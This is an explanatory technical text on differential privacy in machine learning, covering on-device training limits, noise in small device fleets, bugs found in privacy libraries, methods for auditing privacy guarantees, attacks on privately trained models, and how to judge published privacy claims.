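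Battery-powered devices have less capacity for training. *On-device Federated Learning in Smartphones for Detecting Depression from Reddit Posts* (2024) found that larger models used more of an Android phone's battery in each round, and that every phone had to wait for the slowest one. *Quantifying energy and accuracy trade-offs of federated learning on wearable health devices* (Rupaak, Khekare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that federated training used 3.84 kilojoules, compared with 5.93 for training in one place. It took 1,066 seconds instead of 640, which is two thirds longer, although the abstract says "almost 70 times". Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 84.9% even without added noise, so differential privacy would start from a model that is already too weak for medical use.

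Memory severely limits training on the smallest devices, such as wearables, which often have less than 512 KB. Training needs far more memory than running a model, because the device must keep each layer's output until it has calculated the gradients (*Tin-Tin*, 2025). *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory* (2022) first made training possible on a microcontroller with 256 KB. Its method used less than a thousandth of the memory that standard software needs, but did not include differential privacy.

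User-level protection is stronger for the wearer than record-level protection and easier to fit on a microcontroller. Twenty thousand trainable parameters occupy 80 KB at four bytes each. To protect single records with DP-SGD, the device must also hold one example's gradient and a running total of the clipped gradients, which take another 160 KB. The total of 240 KB leaves almost no memory for the layers' outputs. To protect the wearer as a whole, the device needs only the old parameters for comparison, and it can keep those in its slower permanent storage.

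Differential privacy adds no computation on a sensor that only runs a trained model, because the noise was added during training. For this reason, *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) recommends it when running the model must take little computation, and encrypted computation when accuracy matters more. For most wearables and sensors, the practical arrangement is to train the model on a phone or server and send it back to the device.

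### Why small fleets suffer

For a manufacturer with 50 test devices, noise is a bigger obstacle than memory. If each device's update is clipped to a length of at most C, the noise on each coordinate of the average is zC/n, where z is the noise multiplier and n is the number of devices. At z = 7, that is about 0.0011C for 6,500 devices and 0.14C for 50, or 130 times as much. The next table gives the length of the whole noise vector, compared with at most C for the average clipped update.

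| Devices per round | Noise length, 10,000 parameters | Noise length, 2.4 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | 0.11C | 1.7C |
| 500 | 1.4C | 22C |
| 50 | 14C | 217C |

Even Google's smallest keyboard model receives more noise than signal in a single round. It can still learn because, over hundreds of rounds, the updates point in a consistent direction while the correlated noise partly cancels. If 50 devices trained the same model, the noise would be at least 217 times as large as the average update, and no realistic number of rounds would make up for that.

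Lowering the noise multiplier, z, to match the smaller fleet restores the accuracy but ruins the privacy guarantee. Xu and colleagues found that 500 phones with a multiplier of 0.54 gave about the same accuracy as 6,500 phones with a multiplier of 7, because the ratio of noise to phones is nearly equal. They use such small runs to predict accuracy before starting a large one. But with the same pattern of participation, ρ would be about 170 times as high in the small run as in the large one. For 50 devices, the matching multiplier is 0.054, which would give a device that took part in just one round an ε of well over 200.

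Small fleets also lose the benefit of spacing out each device's participation. If fifty devices all join every round, each takes part hundreds of times, whereas a phone in Brazil took part at most three times in 3,600 rounds.

The manufacturer can reduce the problem by shrinking the model, pretraining it on public data and training only the last layer, but these steps rarely make up for a factor of 130. If each device serves many people, such as a monitor on a hospital ward, the privacy unit can be a patient instead of a device. This raises the number of units from 50 to thousands, provided that the hospitals combine their data under secure aggregation or in a TEE. A device with one wearer can train a personal model that never leaves the device, which needs no noise because nothing is released. If the manufacturer only wants to know how many of the 50 wearers had an irregular heartbeat last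 week, a trusted server can publish that count at ε = 1 with an error of about 1.4 people.

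## Testing a guarantee and judging a published claim

A proof of differential privacy applies to an algorithm as designed, but the program that trains the model may clip the wrong quantity, sample records in a way the proof doesn't cover, or omit part of the privacy loss from the total. Testing can expose such mistakes but can't show that there are none.

### Bugs in privacy software

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, checked 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers both times. In the second run, it replaces every noisy result with the one from the first. Everything outside the noisy steps should then be identical, so any difference means raw data have leaked into a part of the program that adds no noise. The tool also measures how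 much the input to each noisy step changed between runs and compares this with the sensitivity declared in the code.

The bugs were mostly small slips:

- SmartNoise SDK capped extreme values, but then calculated its statistics from the uncapped data. One outlier could change the result by any amount.
- Diffprivlib's linear regression used only the lower end of a variable's range to calculate the sensitivity. If the lower end was zero, the sensitivity could be zero too.
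- MOSTLY AI's synthetic data program could run two noisy steps on the same column, each with the full ε, and count only one of them. The true ε was then twice the reported one.
- Opacus used the exact number of training records to set the expected batch size. Under the add-or-remove convention that number is private, though the leak matters mainly for small datasets.

The tool found no violations in several other libraries, including JAX-Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy. That result applies only to the datasets and program paths the researchers tried. They also stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the faulty implementations may contain more bugs.

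### An audit step by step

A privacy audit tests a guarantee by attacking trained models instead of inspecting the code. The guarantee limits how reliably anyone can tell whether a record was in the training data, so an attack that exceeds this limit disproves the claim.

The auditor needs two error rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the attack reports a test record that was in the training data. The false positive rate (FPR) is how often it reports one that wasn't. An (ε, δ) guarantee requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, which rearranges to

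ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues applied this formula to Backpropagation Clipping, a new training method. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001, far better than any earlier method.

1. The auditors made a test record, or canary, that a model would easily remember. They took an image of a digit, gave it the wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in the corner. To find a good image, they had tried 25 and kept the one that leaked most.
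2. They trained 100,000 models on the usual 60,000 images and another 100,000 on the same images plus the canary.
3. They measured each model's loss on the canary and guessed "included" if it was below 2.64. They had chosen this threshold using separate models, because choosing it on the models under test would have made the attack look better than it was.
4. The attack guessed "included" for 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and 174 of those trained without it.
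5. To allow for luck, they calculated Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard way to find which true rates are compatible with a count. The TPR was almost certainly above 4.491% and the FPR below 0.274%. The chance of an error here was less than one in ten billion.
6. They put these cautious rates into the formula: ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.79.

The true ε was therefore at least 2.79, more than ten times the claimed 0.21. With 174 false positives, the claimed ε would allow only about 216 true positives.

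The cause was a mistake in handling the batch size of 4,096. The program averaged the loss over the batch before clipping, so it clipped gradients that were already divided by 4,096. It then divided the sensitivity by 4,096 as well, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the noise. Tramèr and colleagues suggest checking that a batch's summed gradient is no longer than the batch size times the claimed sensitivity of one example, which would have caught the error.

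The audit disproved the claim but did not measure the full size of the error. The privacy loss ρ grows with the square of the factor by which the noise is too small, so the ρ that anyone could prove for the faulty program was almost 17 million times the claimed value.

Step 5 matters most in small audits. If an attack makes one correct detection and no false ones, the formula gives an infinite ε unless it allows for luck, but results from a couple more models could undo that evidence. The number of models also limits the ε an audit can establish. With 1,000 models in each group, even a perfect attack can't establish an ε above about 5.6 at 95% confidence. Reaching 10 would take about 81,000 per group.

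Tramèr and colleagues estimate that they could have rejected the claim of 0.21 with 99% confidence using far fewer models. Training 1,000 would have been enough, by their estimate, and would have taken about eight hours on one GPU, but it isn't feasible to train a large language model 1,000 times for an audit.

### Audits in a single training run

Steinke and colleagues showed how to audit a model with one training run by using many canaries. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the attacker guesses which canaries were included, and can skip the uncertain ones. If the training is ε-differentially private, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or about 73% at ε = 1.

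Suppose there are 1,000 canaries and the attacker makes 100 guesses, of which 90 are right. At ε = 1, the expected number of correct guesses would be at most 73, and the chance of getting 90 or more right would be below one in 10,000. If δ is negligible, this result rules out any ε below about 1.6 at 95% confidence.

The drawback of a one-run audit is that its lower bound may be well below the true ε. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that an audit that trains the model repeatedly can get arbitrarily close to the true ε, given the right data and enough runs. For some algorithms, one-run audits seem to give a bound that stays below it.

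Newer methods narrow the gap. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) tests a one-run audit on a faulty version of DP-SGD. The audit detected the fault at every claimed ε, whereas an earlier one-run method missed it at larger values. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report tight results in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* for several algorithms, including some with δ above zero, for which they say no earlier one-run method was tight.

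*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) improves on the yes-or-no guesses. An auditor who can see the gradients during training gets a numerical score for each canary, and turning that score into a guess discards the strength of the evidence. The paper's method adds up the scores instead, and the normalised sum approximately follows a normal distribution, which gives a higher lower bound on ε from the same run.

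### Audits that leave the training data alone

One-run audits still require someone to add or withhold training records. On a large production system this takes a lot of engineering work, and outsiders can't do it.

Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, avoid it for models that protect only the labels in their training data, such as whether a user clicked on an advertisement. After training, the auditor flips a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a training record with its real label or with a substitute predicted by another model. The attacker has to tell which label was shown. An earlier version of the same model can supply the substitutes, so the audit may need no extra training.

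The researchers, who work at Meta, tried this on image classifiers trained with four label-private methods.

| Claimed ε | Measured ε, range over the four methods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 to 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.86 to 2.22 |
| No privacy | 2.13 to 2.53 |

The audit measured an ε of about 2 where the claimed value was 10, but it measured little more for models with no protection at all. The low result is therefore little reassurance, because the audit could hardly distinguish a weak guarantee from none.

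*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for outsiders. The auditor collects some records that were in the training data, such as old Wikipedia pages, and some that weren't, such as pages written after training. But old and new texts differ anyway. If the known training texts are books from before 2020 and the others are books from after 2023, an attacker could separate them by vocabulary alone. A careless audit would attribute that success to a leak from the model, even if the model always gave everyone the same answer.

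Their correction estimates, from each text's content alone, how likely it is to be a training text. If that probability is 99%, a correct guess is weak evidence about the model, and one version of the method counts it only about 1% of the time. A guess always counts if the probability is 50%. In a test where the true leakage was known, the uncorrected audit eventually overstated it as the two groups of texts grew more different, while the corrected audit stayed valid. The method fails if the groups have nothing in common. Nobody can certify the estimated probabilities, so the researchers recommend publishing them for others to challenge.

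| Audit | Training runs needed | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated training | Often 1,000 or more | Control of the whole training process | Cost |
| Single run | One | Control over which canaries enter the data | The bound may be far below the true ε |
| Substitute labels | None, if an earlier model exists | Training records and realistic substitute labels | Unrealistic labels look like leakage |
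| Known training and other records | None | Some records of each kind | Differences between the groups look like leakage |

### When the audited and proved values differ

If a sound audit gives a higher ε than the developer claims, the claim is wrong. The code may have a bug, or the proof may rest on a false assumption, as when developers shuffle their data but calculate ε for random sampling. *SnapAudit* (2025), an audit of systems that put private examples in a language model's prompt, measured an ε of 17.34 against a claimed 16. The paper traces the excess to the classical formula for Gaussian noise, which gives too little noise when ε is large.

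An audited ε below the proved one is normal. The attack may be weak, or the audit too small. The proof may also overstate the privacy loss for this model, since it usually covers the worst possible data and an attacker who sees every training step. Kalemaj and colleagues give similar reasons for their own gap. A developer who measures 0.5 at a proved ε of 8 therefore can't advertise 0.5.

A loose audit can also miss a real fault. *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024) reports that an early version of a synthetic data program had a true ε about twice the claimed one. Only an audit whose bound is close to the true ε can detect an error of this size. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) examines single steps of DP-SGD with a claimed ε of 1.27. Audits that bounded ε directly found no violation even when too little noise had raised the true value to 2.17.

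Auditors can get a much tighter lower bound on ε by using the whole trade-off curve between false alarms and misses. Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10%. The basic formula gives an ε of at least 1.6. If the auditor knows that there was a single release with Gaussian noise, the same rates imply an ε of almost 6 at δ = 0.00001.

Even a tight test can miss some faults. An audit of single steps would probably miss a bug in how the program samples its batches, as the 2023 paper acknowledges. *SnapAudit* describes a programmer who confuses the variance of the noise with its standard deviation. If the standard deviation should be 0.85, the program uses 0.72 and adds too little noise. If it should be above 1, the same mistake adds too much noise, which harms only accuracy. A developer who tests only at small ε, where the noise is large, will therefore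 miss the violation.

### Attacks on privately trained models

Other experiments measure the success of known attacks on private models, without calculating a bound on ε. In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 with and without differential privacy. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, prefix-tuning and P-tuning, which train far fewer parameters.

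For the first attack, the researchers hid about 92 copies of the sentence "The secret code is hzdh0831" in about 37,000 samples of Wikipedia text, so that it made up 0.25% of them. They then gave the model the start of the sentence and ranked the true code among 1,000 generated candidates. The models trained with full fine-tuning and LoRA reproduced the code when trained without differential privacy. Training with privacy made the code much harder to extract, even with a guarantee as weak as ε = 50. The guarantee covered single samples, so even at ε = 1 it ensured almost nothing for 92 copies together, and the protection came from how the noise affected this attack in practice.

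The second attack was meant to distinguish 10,000 news articles in the training data from 1,000 others. Its score, the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a training article above one of the others, both chosen at random, so guessing gives 50%. Without differential privacy, the score was 97.8% for full fine-tuning, above 80% for LoRA and around 60% for the other two methods. With differential privacy, all four scores fell to about 58%, and lowering ε further made little difference. Du and colleagues suggest that current attacks may be too weak to detect the extra protection. The AUC is an average, so a few unusual articles could be much easier to detect.

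The results are less reassuring when an attacker can see the output of a model's inner layers, which some companies let customers retrieve, for example to build a search engine. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* tests whether an attacker can use these outputs to recognise training images. The table shows the attack's accuracy at the most revealing layer tested, with ε = 8 for both private methods.

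| Images | No privacy | DP-SGD | DP-SGD with layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.1% | 69.8% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.1% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| CelebA (faces) | 72.4% | 68.5% | 65.6% |

Ordinary DP-SGD lowered the accuracy by only one to four percentage points. The method in the last column first uses public images to find which layers leak most, then reduces those layers' share of each clipped gradient. The total clipped length stays within the same limit, so ε doesn't change. Two models with the same ε can therefore differ in how well they resist a particular attack.

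None of these results contradicts the guarantee, because an ε of 8 allows attack accuracy above 99.9%. If half the images were training images, 69.8% accuracy would imply only that ε is at least about 0.84.

*VaultGemma* describes how Google tested its private language model of the same name for memorised text. The team took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted a match as exact if every token agreed and as approximate if up to 10% differed. VaultGemma produced no matches of either kind, while all the non-private Gemma models in the comparison produced some.

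The test found no matches in a million samples, so the true rate is probably below three in a million. If the samples were representative, a rate that low would still allow up to about 38,000 memorised sequences among the 12.7 billion in the training data. The test also detects only near-copies, so it would miss a model that revealed someone's diagnosis in different words or showed only whether a text was in the training data.

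### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Differential privacy's guarantee covers every record and every attack, but an experiment can test only a few of each. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if the canary in the digit experiment had revealed nothing, that would not have confirmed the guarantee, because another image might have revealed something. Attacks also improve, and a company can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. A failed attack is most informative when the same attack works well on a model trained without differential privacy, as in the GPT-2 experiments.

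These tests check whether a model reveals that a record was in its training data, or repeats what the record contained. They also don't measure statistical inference about a person. In Jayaraman and Evans's experiments, the attack on the Texas hospital model identified Hispanic patients about equally well whether or not they were in the training data, so an audit would count almost none of this as leakage. To measure that kind of profiling, a tester has to try the attack on people outside the training data and compare its accuracy with what an attacker could achieve without the model.

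### A checklist for published claims

Khavkin and Toch criticise companies for disclosing too little about their privacy parameters. Google's announcement of its Recorder statistics is an example, because it left out δ and described a stronger privacy unit than the technical paper did.

The table applies seven questions to VaultGemma, whose developers disclosed much more.

| Question | VaultGemma |
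|---|---|
| What is the privacy unit? | One sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a whole document. |
| What are ε and δ, and for which neighbouring datasets? | ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for datasets in which one sequence is either present or blanked out. |
| What period or set of releases does the guarantee cover? | One training run. |
| What did the developers leave outside the guarantee? | The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and which Google built without differential privacy. The stated ε also leaves out the smaller runs used to choose the settings. |
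| Whom do people have to trust? | Google, which held the raw text and added the noise. |
| How did the developers calculate ε? | With privacy loss distributions, using Google's open-source accounting library. The batches came from truncated Poisson sampling, which matches the calculation. |
| Did anyone audit the result? | Google ran the memorisation test but reported no audited ε. |

The sampling and accounting are sound as described, and the disclosure is detailed enough for an expert to recalculate ε. The weak points are the small privacy unit and the lack of an audit that could catch a programming error.

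A reader can't assess a claim that omits the unit of privacy or ε, even if the other questions have good answers. The period the guarantee covers deserves the most attention when a system runs continuously. If the system depends on protected hardware, the reader should also ask about side channels.

### Public registries

According to *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), anyone comparing deployments usually has to search through technical papers, blog posts and talks by the organisations themselves. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a remedy in 2019, an "Epsilon Registry" in which organisations would publish how they use differential privacy so that others could learn from their choices. *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026), a set of conference slides, traces the current registry effort to this idea and describes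 better industry norms as a hoped-for result.

*A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, on the blog Ted is writing things, has a main list that includes only projects that have published their parameters and privacy unit. Projects that merely mention differential privacy appear at the end.

There is also now a formal public registry, the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry, which the open-source privacy project OpenDP and its partners announced in 2025 (OpenDP, *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*). NIST proposed to host it and published a draft plan in September 2025 (NIST, *Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, 2025), which was open for public comment until 5 December 2025. As of March 2026, the group was still revising the plan in response to the comments (OpenDP, *References and resources*).

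Under NIST's proposal, the community supplies the descriptions. An entry can therefore show that an organisation has stated its unit and ε, but somebody still has to test whether the software provides that guarantee.
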